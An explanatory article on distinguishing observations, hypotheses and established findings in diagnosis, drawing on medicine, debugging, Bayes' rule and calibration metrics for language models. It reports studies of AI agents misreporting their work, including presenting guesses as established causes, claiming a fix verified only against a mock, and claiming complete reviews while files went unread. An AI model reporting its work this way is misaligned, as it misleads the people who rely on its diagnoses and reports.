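# Marking hypotheses as hypotheses in AI diagnostic reasoning

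## What separates a hypothesis from a finding

Diagnostic reasoning uses the signs of a problem to look for its cause. Doctors reason this way from a fever or a scan, and engineers from an error log. Both now give part of this work to large language models and to AI agents, which are language models that can open files, run commands and query monitoring systems on their own. An agent's answer often contains guesses as well as observations. Marking a hypothesis as a hypothesis means wording a guess so that readers can recognise it as one.

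### One graph and one sentence

In an invented example, a company releases a new version of its web service at 14:00. By 14:10, about one in five requests is timing out, meaning the server doesn't answer within the time allowed. The company asks its AI agent to find out why. The agent opens a single graph, which shows the load on the service's database climbing steeply from shortly after 14:00 until it nears the maximum. The agent then writes, "The root cause is database overload."

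Database overload may be the root cause of the timeouts, but several other explanations would produce the same graph. The new release might contain a bug that sends every query to the database fifty times, in which case the overload is real but the release caused it. Or the release might have broken something outside the database, so that requests time out, browsers keep retrying, and the retries overload the database. Or a scheduled backup might have started at 14:00 and raised the load without causing the timeouts. Calling the overload the "root" cause also claims that nothing earlier caused it, and a graph of database load provides no evidence about that.

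### Observation, hypothesis, established finding

An observation is something that somebody saw or measured in the case, such as a log line, a test result or the height of a curve at 14:10. A hypothesis is a proposed cause that fits the observations but that no test has yet distinguished from other possible causes. It becomes an established finding when a test has made that distinction and the evidence in the case supports it.

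The agent observed high load on the database, but its claim that overload caused the timeouts is a hypothesis worded as a finding. It could have written the same six words after spending an hour ruling out the alternatives, so a reader who has only those words cannot tell whether it ruled them out.

The distinction between an observation and a hypothesis is simple but easily lost in practice. *LLM-as-an-Investigator* (Marozzo and Liò, 2026) presents an agent for diagnosing mechanical, electrical and hydraulic faults, and illustrates the distinction with a water pump. "The pump hums but does not start" is an observation, while "I think the non-return valve is faulty" is a hypothesis about the cause. The agent treats the hypothesis as a candidate to investigate, not as evidence. Even the observation does not establish the cause, because a hum suggests that the motor has power but is consistent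 with both a worn starting capacitor and a mechanical obstruction.

Mixing hypotheses with findings can mislead later analysis. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026), a study of software faults in self-driving heavy vehicles, describes a ticket whose human reporter blamed the speed control. A baseline model could query the vehicle's telemetry, but it based all three of its hypotheses on the reporter's theory. A separate agent that never saw the theory correctly traced the fault to a terrain check, which it could do only because the ticket still contained the reporter's observation of a brief overspeed. This was the one clear instance in 12 cases, so the problem can occur, but the study gives little indication of how often. In another of the 12, the reporter's own guess was valuable: two experts each rated it 5, and no other AI analyst had produced it. It is therefore sensible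 to keep both the observation and the guess, but to record them separately.

A hypothesis becomes a finding when it passes a test whose result would differ depending on which rival hypothesis is true. Google's *Effective Troubleshooting* describes the ideal test as one with mutually exclusive alternatives, so that the result rules some hypotheses in and others out. In its case study, an application had suddenly become almost ten times slower. Poor indexing seemed a plausible cause, because a developer noticed that the slowdown coincided with a rise in a kind of database call often associated with it. Then the engineers saw that images, which did not come from that database, had slowed down too, so the correlation was spurious. Much later, the application's developers traced the delay to a bug in its access control, which a security scanner had set off thousands of times.

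A similar test would help with the failing web service. The engineers could put the old release back on half of the servers, restart all of them, and leave both halves connected to the same database. If an overloaded database were enough to cause the timeouts, both halves would keep failing. If only the half with the new release fails, the cause lies in the release. All the servers are restarted because a restart alone can clear a fault. If the engineers restarted only the servers with the old release, they couldn't tell whether the restart or the old release had helped.

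| Kind of statement | In the failing service | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Database load rose to near its maximum soon after 14:00 | A reading from a graph |
| Hypothesis | Database overload causes the timeouts | It fits the graph, and so do its rivals |
| Established finding | The new release causes the timeouts | Only the servers running it fail, with the same database behind all of them |

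The last row assumes that the test comes out that way. "Established" is also weaker than "certain". Google's engineers concede that definitive proof, meaning reproducing the problem at will, is hard to get in a live system, and that they often find only probable causal factors. Several conditions may have to coincide before anything breaks, and engineers are reluctant to take a service down again just to confirm the cause. A finding therefore holds only against the alternative explanations that someone thought of and tested, and a new one can reopen it.

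A successful repair does not necessarily show which hypothesis about the cause was right. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined conversations between software developers and coding agents. One of their categories covers hypotheses or observations that an agent presents as an established cause. In one case, an application played no sound. Its audio passed through a chain of components, and a helper agent suggested that the last component might not be receiving any audio. The final report stated as fact that this component produced a stream without audio data, although no observation made in between justified dropping the "might". The developers later restored the sound by bypassing the whole chain, but this still did not show which part of the chain had been at fault.

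### How likely a claim is, and what anyone has checked

Suppose the agent had written "The root cause is probably database overload." That is better, but "probably" gives only a rough likelihood. The reader also needs to know the claim's evidential status, meaning what has and hasn't been checked. "One graph fits this; I have not compared it with the release or the backup" gives that status but no likelihood.

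Whether a claim is likely is a separate question from whether anyone has tested it. If eight of the company's last ten outages came from a new release, an engineer who hears about the timeouts could reasonably call the release the likely cause before looking at anything. Google's chapter, too, recommends recent changes as a productive place to start. The claim would still be completely untested. Yang and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which a claim was tested but the test gave little more reason to believe it. An agent rebuilt a plugin that used to hang, then ran a start-up test, which passed in 19 milliseconds. The test used a mock client, a stand-in for the real services the plugin has to talk to. The agent reported that the plugin should now start normally, but the user tried it at once and it hung.

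During an outage, a hypothesis can become a finding within an hour. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a serious failure on 18 November 2025, which its chief executive described in *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). By 13:37 the engineers were confident that a faulty configuration file had triggered it. At 14:24 they loaded an older version of the file and watched the system recover. That test turned their hypothesis into a finding, even though their confidence may have changed very little in those 47 minutes.

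Professions that advise decision-makers on uncertain matters have long separated how likely a claim is from how well it is supported. The UN's climate panel uses a different scale for each. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) defines likelihood as a probability, and confidence as a summary of the evidence (its type, amount, quality and consistency) and the degree of agreement. Under the note, readers should not interpret confidence as a probability, and writers must not use "about as likely as not" to mean that they do not know. The same rule applies to diagnosis. An agent that has looked at nothing and an agent that has found strong evidence on both sides might each put the chance of overload at 50%, but their readers should do quite different things next.

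US intelligence agencies follow a comparable rule. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by ODNI, the office that oversees those agencies, separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the basis for the judgment, and bars analysts from stating both in the same sentence. The rule addresses a practical problem, since the National Intelligence University reports that questions from senior readers had revealed confusion over sentences that did both. The standard also requires analysts to distinguish the underlying information from their assumptions and judgments, which is much like separating observation from hypothesis.

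Evidential status is a record of the checks themselves, so it differs somewhat from either institution's "confidence", which is a grade someone gives after weighing the evidence. In its note, the climate panel also asks for this record, which it calls a "traceable account". For a diagnosis, the record is often more useful than the grade, because an engineer can see what to check next from "not yet compared with the old release" but can learn only roughly how sure the writer feels from "medium confidence".

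### Uncertainty markers and calibration

An uncertainty marker, or hedge, is a word or phrase that shows how committed a writer is to a claim, such as "possibly", "I am fairly sure" or "not yet confirmed". Linguists also use the term "epistemic markers", and Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) note in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* that these can strengthen a claim ("I am sure that") or weaken it ("might"). English speakers can choose whether to say where their information came from, while Turkish marks some of this in its verb forms. *Benchmarking Source-Sensitive Reasoning in Turkish* (2026) draws on a linguistic theory that treats the source of information and the speaker's commitment to it as separate.

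A text can contain many hedges and still give no information about its evidence. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) distinguishes markers that tie a claim to an identifiable basis from what it calls performed hesitancy, wording that sounds uncertain but has no such basis. "Judging by the load graph, the database may be overloaded" ties the claim to the load graph. "Outages are complex and many factors may play a role" would be performed hesitancy, and would be equally true of any outage.

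For the likelihood half of the message there is a standard test of quality. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and how often the claims turn out true. If an agent names ten causes and calls each of them "80% likely", eight should be right. As a formula, with p for the stated confidence:

P(claim is correct | stated confidence = p) = p

Calibration is defined over collections of claims. One wrong diagnosis made at 80% confidence doesn't show that an agent is miscalibrated, since two in ten such diagnoses should be wrong. Even ten diagnoses are too few to judge by, because a perfectly calibrated agent would get exactly eight right only about three times in ten. When an agent states its confidence in words, someone first has to convert the words to numbers, and there is no standard conversion. "Likely" means 66 to 100% on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's scale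 and 55 to 80% on the US intelligence agencies' scale.

A model can also be well calibrated without investigating anything. Suppose an agent answers "the latest release, 80% likely" to every outage without opening a log. If releases cause four in five outages, its calibration is perfect, but it will give the same answer on the day the backup is to blame. Good calibration shows that a model's probabilities are accurate on average, but not whether anyone has checked the proposed cause of a particular outage.

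### What a mislabelled guess costs

People act differently on a guess than on a finding. If the team running the failing service takes a guess about the database as a finding, it may spend the afternoon moving to a bigger one while the faulty release stays in place. A doctor who reads "the cause is pneumonia" sees less reason to order the scan that would have shown a blood clot in the lung. Yang and colleagues warn that treating an unisolated cause as settled can misdirect repairs, and Marozzo and Liò add that it can waste time and reduce trust. Engineers working without AI also lose time to wrong hypotheses. On the day of Cloudflare's outage, they first suspected an attack, and some of them took the coincidental failure of the company's status page, which was hosted elsewhere, as a sign that an attacker was targeting both systems. They also spent about an hour and a half trying to revive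 a storage service that was failing only because of the real fault. Wrong hypotheses are a normal part of any search, and the engineers got past theirs because they kept looking. Recording a hypothesis as the answer is a more serious mistake because it ends the search.

### Three questions to ask of a diagnosis

A diagnosis can fail in three ways. The model may lack grounds for the cause it names, its wording may not show whether it has those grounds, or the reader may misunderstand the wording. Any one of these failures can occur without the other two.

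A diagnosis can lack grounds even when every observation behind it is accurate. In *Causely* (2026), a software vendor's benchmark of its own product, the testers asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex for the root cause of an incident that had never happened. Codex found real connection errors in the logs and gave a plausible explanation, tracing them to the restart of another component 74 minutes earlier.

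A model's wording can misrepresent how certain the model is or how much work it did. In July 2026, Anthropic reported a surprising number of cases in which its model Claude Opus 5 confidently stated an answer it was unsure of. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents left at least one required file entirely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, between 59% and 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review or did not mention the unread files.

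Readers can misjudge how likely a hypothesis is even when the model marks it as a hypothesis. An agent may change its sentence to "Database overload is a possible cause," but Ulmer and colleagues cite studies in which people used and understood "possible" for probabilities anywhere from 17 to 89%.

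## How doctors and engineers keep a diagnosis open

Doctors often have to act on a cause that nobody has confirmed. Their standard procedure is to draw up a differential diagnosis, a list of the causes that could explain a case, and keep it open while tests narrow it. The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a loop. Clinicians gather information, interpret it and name a working diagnosis, then repeat these steps until they judge that they know enough. The working diagnosis is a hypothesis that they act on but may still revise.

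### From a list of causes to a working diagnosis

Suppose a woman comes to an emergency department with a cough, shortness of breath and sharp pain on one side of her chest. Her doctor first lists causes that fit: pneumonia, a muscle strained by coughing, and a pulmonary embolism (a blood clot blocking an artery in the lung).

The doctor then ranks the causes by danger as well as likelihood. Pneumonia may be the most likely of the three, but an embolism can kill quickly. The National Academies explain that for such diseases, the benefit of prompt treatment can greatly exceed the harm of unnecessary treatment, so doctors need little suspicion before they test or treat. The doctor might reasonably check for a clot that has a 5% chance before confirming a pneumonia that has a 60% chance.

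The doctor then chooses a test. Taking the woman's temperature would help little, because pneumonia and embolism can both cause a fever. A scan of the arteries in her lungs distinguishes them much better. Doctors describe a test's accuracy by its sensitivity, the share of people with the disease who test positive, and its specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. If a test had a sensitivity of 100%, a negative result would rule the disease out, and if it had a specificity of 100%, a positive result would confirm it. Almost no test reaches either figure, so most results only change how likely the disease is.

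If the scan shows no clot, the doctor updates the list, and pneumonia becomes the working diagnosis. Treatment can start at this point, because clinicians need only enough information to choose the next step well, not certainty. The patient's response to treatment is new evidence about the cause. Before clinicians do anything risky, though, the committee wants them to recheck the leading diagnosis by asking whether it adequately explains the signs and symptoms, whether it fits this patient's physiology and risk factors, and whether a single diagnosis is enough.

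Finally, the doctor says what would overturn the working diagnosis. Here the doctor might say, "I think this is pneumonia. If you are no better in three days, or if you cough up blood, come back, because I would then want to look for a clot again." The committee also asks clinicians to tell patients how uncertain a working diagnosis is and to let them know each time it changes.

### The same procedure in debugging

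Software engineers can look for a bug in much the same way. Zeller's textbook chapter *Scientific Debugging* recommends treating a failing program as a natural phenomenon. The engineer observes the failure, invents a hypothesis consistent with the observations, uses it to make a prediction, and tests the prediction with an experiment. If the prediction holds, the engineer refines the hypothesis, and if it fails, the engineer looks for another. Zeller reserves the word "diagnosis" for the theory at the end of this process, which explains the earlier observations and predicts future ones.

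The chapter's example is a small program that should sort numbers but, given 11 and 14, prints 0 and 11. One hypothesis is that nothing goes wrong until the sorting routine starts, which predicts that the routine receives a correct list. Zeller inspects the program's memory at that moment and finds three numbers (11, 14 and 0) instead of two, so the hypothesis is wrong. The next hypothesis is that the routine fails because it receives the wrong length, 3 instead of 2. Zeller pauses the program, changes the 3 to a 2 by hand and lets it continue, and the output is correct. He then corrects the line that passes on the wrong length, and the program works. Zeller treats the failure with the original line and the success with the corrected one as proof of the cause, but notes that the program could still contain other defects.

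The pair of runs is stronger evidence than a single successful prediction, because rival hypotheses often make the same prediction. The load graph in the failing web service, for example, was consistent with several causes.

A programmer can often repeat a failure, changing one thing each time, but a doctor cannot rerun a patient's week without the infection. Engineers running a live service can experiment, but each experiment may affect customers. Google tells its engineers to get the service working as well as possible before they look for the cause, and to save the logs while they are restoring it. They should then test the most likely causes first, allowing for the risk that each test poses to the system. They also have to remember that a test can change the results of later ones. For example, detailed logging may worsen the slowness they are trying to explain.

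Both Zeller and Google advise engineers to write down what they try. Zeller's logbook has columns for the hypothesis, prediction, experiment, observation and conclusion. A colleague can quickly see whether each hypothesis has been tested, because an untested one has nothing in the last three columns.

### The failing web service in numbers

Bayes' rule is the exact form of the updating step. Suppose the team with the failing web service is considering three causes: a bad release, an overloaded database and an expired certificate. A certificate is a file that a machine uses to prove its identity. If it has expired on one of the five machines behind the service, about a fifth of requests could fail. Before running any tests, the team gives the three causes starting probabilities, called priors, of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. The calculation assumes that exactly one of the three causes is true.

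P(cause | result) = P(result | cause) × P(cause) / P(result)

P(result | cause) is the likelihood, which is how probable the result would be if that cause were the true one. P(result) is the sum of P(result | cause) × P(cause) over all three causes, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The team rolls back the release by putting the old version on every server, but the errors continue. If the release were to blame, this would be surprising but not impossible, because a release can alter data in ways that a rollback doesn't undo. The team sets this likelihood at 0.10. An overloaded database would probably stay overloaded (0.90), and an expired certificate would certainly stay expired (1.00). Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.05, 0.27 and 0.20. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.52, gives probabilities of about 0.10 for the release, 0.52 for the database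 and 0.38 for the certificate.

An engineer then checks the certificate and finds it valid. The check would almost never give this result if an expired certificate were the cause, so the likelihood is 0.01. For each of the other two causes, the likelihood is 0.98, which leaves a small chance that the certificate has expired without causing the outage.

| Cause | Before any test | Errors continue after rollback | Certificate is valid |
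|---|---|---|---|
| Bad release | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Database overload | 0.30 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| Expired certificate | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.01 |

The last column adds up to 1.01 because of rounding. The release rose from 0.10 to 0.16, although the certificate check did not test it. When one cause drops out, the others share its probability in proportion to what they already had. Database overload reached 0.84 in the same way. It leads because evidence counted against other hypotheses, and nobody has examined the database since the first graph.

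At 0.84, the team can write "The cause is probably database overload", but not "The cause is database overload". Even if every input is right, a diagnosis at this level is wrong about one time in six. The inputs are also rough estimates. If the chance of errors continuing after the rollback of a bad release is 0.30 instead of 0.10, the probability of overload falls from 0.84 to 0.64. The list of causes may also be incomplete. If the team had given unlisted causes, such as a scheduled backup, a prior of 0.10 and scaled down the other priors, and if those causes made both test results as likely as overload does, overload would again end up at 0.64 and the unlisted causes at 0.24.

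To establish the cause, the team needs an experiment that changes only the load on the database. It could start two fresh copies of the database and send half of the requests to each. One copy would have half the original's capacity, so that it is as heavily loaded as the original was, and the other would have several times as much. The same servers, running the same release, would use both. If overload causes the timeouts, only requests to the small copy will time out. Otherwise, requests to both copies should time out at about the same rate.

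Suppose that only the requests to the small copy time out, and that the team had put the chance of this result at 0.95 if overload is the cause and 0.02 if it isn't. The probability of overload then rises from 0.84 to more than 0.99. The claim becomes an established finding because the two halves differed only in load, whether or not anyone calculated a probability. The team still wouldn't know what overloaded the database, so they would need another round of testing before calling overload the "root" cause.

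### Premature closure

After the rollback, when overload was at 0.52, a tired team might have declared the case solved and ordered a bigger database. Doctors call this premature closure, which means settling on a diagnosis before there is enough evidence.

*Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (2005) examined 100 diagnostic errors and found that the most common cause was premature closure, which means no longer considering alternatives after reaching an initial diagnosis. Ninety of the errors involved injury, including 33 deaths. The researchers reviewed patient records and interviewed the clinicians where they could. They found faults in thinking in 74% of the cases and faults in the organisation, such as poor teamwork or inefficient processes, in 65%. Most cases had several causes. Inadequate knowledge was uncommon, which suggests that many of these doctors could have thought of the right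 diagnosis if they had kept looking.

The 100 errors came from autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports, so the study cannot show how often premature closure occurs in ordinary practice. Typical estimates put the overall rate of diagnostic error at 10 to 15%, according to AHRQ PSNet, a patient-safety website, which also warns of hindsight bias. This bias is a particular problem in judging premature closure. Whether a doctor closed a case too early depends on what the evidence supported at the time, and a reviewer who already knows the right answer may overestimate how obvious the alternatives were. *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology* partly avoided the problem by using the physicians' own reflections on their errors, and premature closure was again among the most common types.

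The habit is hard to remove because it comes from a skill that usually works. Experienced clinicians recognise many diseases by their pattern, and according to the National Academies, a distinctive enough match can lead to a diagnosis without slower analysis. The risk increases when a disease presents unusually. Asking doctors to re-analyse their first hypotheses has reduced premature closure in several studies, although *Experienced physicians benefit from analyzing initial diagnostic hypotheses* notes that more analysis doesn't always improve the decision. Medical AI models can also settle on a diagnosis too early.

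Wording matters because several clinicians often treat the same patient. Bhise, Rajan and colleagues (2017) argue in *Defining and Measuring Diagnostic Uncertainty in Medicine* that noting uncertainty in the medical record could help later clinicians tell an uncertain diagnosis from a confirmed one.

### What clinicians say and write

Britain's General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, tells them to explain to patients when a diagnosis is uncertain. Cox, Hatfield and Fritz (2024) studied what doctors do in *How and why do doctors communicate diagnostic uncertainty*. They gave 36 doctors from five UK hospitals four written cases, none of which had a certain diagnosis. The doctors told an interviewer exactly what they would tell a typical patient. The invitation to take part did not mention uncertainty, to avoid influencing their answers.

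The doctors implied uncertainty, with phrases such as "most likely", more often than they stated it outright. One case was a 40-year-old man with three years of abdominal pain and normal test results. Irritable bowel syndrome was the most likely explanation, but no test can confirm it. Half of the doctors presented it as a definite diagnosis, and only one said it might be wrong. In another case, a 75-year-old woman had mild anaemia, and the doctors were ordering tests for several causes, including a blood cancer. Of the 36 doctors, 83% named a harmless cause and 42% mentioned cancer. When tests did not explain a man's severe headache, 25% acknowledged that they had no clear cause, while 28% offered a harmless one as speculation.

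Most of the doctors also told patients when to come back, the last step of the differential procedure, but they usually didn't explain why. In the headache case, 77% gave this advice without mentioning that they might have missed something, and one doctor mentioned it. Patients who aren't told this know which symptoms to watch for but may not realise that those symptoms would suggest the diagnosis might be wrong.

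The doctors explained their choices mainly by the effect on the patient, but they disagreed about that effect. Many thought that naming an unlikely cancer would worry patients needlessly, while a few thought that leaving it out would worry them more, because they would wonder whether anyone had considered it. Some doctors expected openness to build trust, and others feared it would make them look incompetent.

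Two further studies came closer to real consultations. In *Clinicians' tolerance for uncertainty and communication about uncertainty with older adults*, trainee doctors discussed a case of anaemia with a standardised patient, an actor trained to play the part. They expressed uncertainty an average of 14 times per consultation, two thirds of the time implicitly. Khazen, Sullivan and colleagues (2022), in *Anatomy of diagnosis in a clinical encounter*, recorded 28 real urgent-care visits with seven physicians, who frequently acknowledged uncertainty. In 10 visits, the physician's wording became more certain as the visit went on. One physician told a patient with a painful toe that it was "most likely" gout, and by the end said it "sounds like gout", citing a similar attack a few months earlier and the look of the toe.

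The percentages in these studies are hard to compare because the researchers classified the same words differently. Khazen and colleagues counted "probably" as a sign of certainty, whereas Cox and colleagues treated "probable" as a way of telling the patient that the diagnosis isn't definite.

Doctors also leave out qualifiers when they write for one another. Chen, Nagendran and colleagues (2021), in *The diagnostic certainty levels of junior clinicians*, examined 850 admission forms that 71 doctors below consultant grade filled in at a London hospital in March 2019. Each form has a field headed "working diagnosis". The doctors expressed no uncertainty in 309 of the 420 entries that gave a single diagnosis (74%), compared with 84 of the 430 that gave several (20%).

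The figure of 74% somewhat overstates the problem. Of the single entries, 83 were symptoms, signs or laboratory results, such as "chest pain", which need no qualifier. But even if all 83 were unmarked, 226 of the 337 entries that named a condition (67%) would still be unmarked. Some of those cases may have been straightforward. Chen and colleagues couldn't link the forms to the final diagnoses, so nobody knows how many of the unmarked entries were right.

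Reviews of the wider literature show little agreement on what to measure. Bhise and colleagues read 123 articles on diagnostic uncertainty and found that none defined it. They propose defining it as a clinician's "subjective perception of an inability to provide an accurate explanation" of the patient's problem. This definition covers how unsure the clinician feels, but not what anyone has checked. A doctor who is confident after a glance at the patient has no diagnostic uncertainty in this sense, even though the diagnosis is an untested hypothesis.

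Their review also covers 39 studies that tried to measure diagnostic uncertainty, using methods such as questionnaires, rating scales and searches of medical records for words like "maybe". One study counted doctors as uncertain about heart failure only if they put its probability between 21% and 79%. By that rule, the web team, at 84%, would count as certain that its database was overloaded.

*Communication of Diagnostic Uncertainty in Primary Care* (Dahm, Cattanach and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 19 studies of what doctors say to patients. Doctors stated their uncertainty, implied it or left it out, and patients' reactions were mixed. In one study, 71 parents considered a case of abdominal pain. They trusted a doctor who said "not sure" less than one who implied the uncertainty, and they responded better when the doctor listed the possible diagnoses. A larger study, with 100 doctors and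 a survey of 4,746 patients, found no such negative effect from saying "I don't know".

### How far human practice can guide models

The differential procedure and the logbook are good standards for an AI model's diagnosis, but the average doctor's wording is not. A model that imitated the London admission forms would leave about three quarters of its single diagnoses unmarked. Colleagues reading those forms can at least tell from the heading "working diagnosis" that an entry is provisional, but a model's answer has no such heading unless someone adds one.

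The doctors' reasons for leaving out uncertainty apply only partly to models. A model that talks to patients may also have to consider how much mentioning cancer would frighten them. But an engineer deciding what to test during an outage needs to know which causes are still open, and so does a doctor reading a model's suggestions.

These studies of clinicians' wording also can't show how often a good diagnostician should express uncertainty, because they did not compare the wording with the true diagnoses. In radiology, *Indeterminate CT reporting of adult acute appendicitis* did make that comparison, and found that the share of patients who had appendicitis rose with the certainty stated in their scan reports. When the researchers reclassified the wording of the reports on a fixed scale, without looking at the scans, the share of indeterminate reports fell from 15.5% to 12.0%, which suggests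 that some of the apparent uncertainty came from imprecise language. Agreed terms could help models in the same way, provided that they don't encourage vagueness. *The rules of actionable reporting*, a guide for radiologists, distinguishes appropriate expressions of uncertainty from evasive statements made to avoid commitment, and warns that vague reports leave the referring doctor unsure what to do next.

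## Measuring whether a model's wording matches its confidence

The appendicitis study compared radiologists' words with the patients' true diagnoses. With a language model, researchers can also compare how certain the wording sounds with an estimate of how certain the model is, which would be hard to do with a doctor. To get the estimate, they can ask the model the same question twenty times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and count how often it gives the same answer.

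### Scoring a single diagnosis

*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) turns this comparison into a score from 0 to 1. The method first splits an answer into claims. For example, "Database load is near its maximum, and the cause is probably database overload" contains two claims, the first worded as certain and the second hedged.

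A second language model then gives each claim a decisiveness score, which is the probability that a reader would assign to the claim from its wording alone. A flat statement scores about 1.0, and "probably" scores around 0.7.

To estimate the model's intrinsic confidence, the researchers ask the question again k times (20 in their experiments). The judge counts how many of the new answers contradict the original claim:

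confidence(claim) = 1 − (new answers that contradict the claim) / k

Finally, they compare the two numbers for each of the answer's n claims and average the gaps:

faithfulness(answer) = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness(claim) − confidence(claim)|

A score of 1 means that every claim sounds exactly as certain as the model is. This match is called faithful uncertainty, and a model can miss it by hedging too much or too little.

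Suppose researchers ask the agent ten more times why the web service is failing. It names database overload six times and causes that contradict it four times, so its confidence in overload is 0.6. "The cause is database overload" has a decisiveness of 1.0, which is 0.4 above that confidence, so it scores 0.6. "The cause is probably database overload" has a decisiveness of 0.7, which is only 0.1 above, so it scores 0.9.

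Averaging over claims can hide an overconfident guess. An agent's report might contain nine observations, all stated flatly and repeated in every resample, followed by "The cause is database overload", where the wording and the model's confidence differ by 0.4. The report still averages 0.96, although the team will act on the tenth claim.

The judge counts only contradictions because models often add detail. For example, "Hawaii" and "Honolulu, Hawaii" don't conflict as answers to where Barack Obama was born. This rule works less well for diagnoses. "The new release overloaded the database" does not contradict "The cause is database overload", so a judge could count the two as agreeing even though they call for different repairs.

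Both numbers are also rough. With ten resamples, a confidence of 0.6 has a standard error of about 0.15, so a gap of 0.1 could be noise. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) tested the judge in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* by running the 2024 scoring method on 1,622 sentences that people had rated from 0 to 100. The typical error was about 17 points with OpenAI's GPT-5 as the judge, and about 7 with a small model they trained for the task. Real readers vary more than this test suggests, because the researchers kept only about a quarter of the original ratings, discarding those too far from the average.

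### Comparing confidence with the truth

Faithfulness scores never use the correct answer. Expected calibration error, or ECE, does. To calculate it, researchers sort a model's answers into bands by stated confidence, usually ten of them, and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in band m, and N is the total. Suppose an agent makes 50 diagnoses at 90% confidence and 50 at 60%, and gets 30 right in each group. Accuracy is 0.6 in both groups, so the agent's confidence is off by 0.3 in the first and by 0 in the second, and the ECE is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. When the agent expresses its confidence in words, researchers measure linguistic calibration by using a score for how decisive the wording is in place of the percentage.

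A model can have an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero and still make predictable errors. *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that always states 0.8 confidence and is right 80% of the time, but whose wrong answers all confuse minutes with hours.

Researchers therefore also measure discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. It is 1 for perfect separation and 0.5 for none, so the model that always states 0.8 scores 0.5.

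### The conditional score

Average faithfulness is a poor way to compare models because a model that never hedges can still score well. Its decisiveness is always 1, so its average faithfulness equals its average confidence, which might be 0.9 on easy questions.

Yona and colleagues use a score called conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bands by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each band, and then average the ten results, so uncertain answers count as much as confident ones even if they are rare. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5, because the gap between its wording and its confidence ranges evenly from 0, where it is fully confident, to 1, where it has no confidence.

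The 2024 paper treats 0.5 as the baseline for wording unrelated to confidence. But the formula gives other unrelated wordings a higher score. If a model uses the same decisiveness d for every answer, then

cMFG = 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) / 2

| Wording of every answer | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| "The cause is ..." | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| "The cause is probably ..." | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| A phrase that readers take as even odds | 0.5 | 0.75 |

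A model that scores 0.5 matches its wording to its confidence no better than it would if it never hedged, but a score of 0.7 doesn't show that its hedges are in the right places. Researchers also have to check whether the model's decisiveness rises and falls with its confidence.

### From early chatbots to current models

Early work on matching a model's words to its confidence judged the wording by whether the model's answers were correct. Mielke and colleagues (2022) adjusted a chatbot's wording to the estimated chance that its answer was right, using a few coarse levels of confidence. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) trained an early OpenAI model to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems, either as a percentage or in a phrase such as "medium confidence". The 2024 study instead compared the model's wording with its own resampled answers.

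That study tested five models that are now several generations old: Google's Gemini Nano, Pro and Ultra, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. The models answered short factual questions, some about obscure people and works. With an ordinary prompt, none of them hedged, even on questions where their resampled answers conflicted, and their cMFG scores were between 0.52 and 0.57. When the researchers told the models to hedge if unsure, the best score was 0.70, for Gemini Ultra. A model that put "probably" in front of every answer would score about the same. Decisiveness also correlated only weakly with confidence in the researchers' plots.

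*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives a typical range of 0.5 to 0.7 for current leading models. It doesn't name the models, and the range is almost the same as in the 2024 results.

Tao and colleagues name their models, which are from 2024 and 2025, but they measured calibration instead of faithfulness. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the wording of GPT-5's answers had an ECE of 0.47, so its apparent confidence was off by 47 percentage points on average. Its AUROC was 0.50, which means its wording was no more confident for right answers than for wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had a higher ECE of 0.54, but an instruction to hedge when unsure reduced it to 0.20. The same instruction made almost no difference to GPT-5.

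An agent looking for a fault may reason for pages before it names a cause, which makes its confidence harder to measure. Gani, Meskin and colleagues studied seven openly available models from 2024 and 2025, including DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). Separate attempts at a problem may take different steps, so the researchers couldn't compare attempts step by step. Instead, they kept the reasoning up to a given step, had the model continue from there ten times, and counted how many continuations were consistent with the original step.

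They also estimated confidence in two other ways, one based on the probabilities that the model gave to possible next words and one that also used its internal states. The three methods gave different results for the same text. For QwQ-32B's reasoning on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, average confidence was 0.70 by resampling, 0.61 by word probabilities and 0.82 by the method that used internal states. The average decisiveness of the wording was 0.55, which was far too cautious according to the method that used internal states but nearly right according to word probabilities.

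Part of the disagreement comes from scale. The word-probability method produces a number with no upper limit, which the researchers divide by 8 and cap at 1. But the choice of method still affects any conclusion about whether a model hedges too little or too much. QwQ-32B got only 11% of these questions right, so by all three methods it was far more confident in its steps than its final answers warranted. Gani and colleagues found that training a model to reason did not by itself bring its wording closer to its confidence.

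### Whether a marker keeps its meaning

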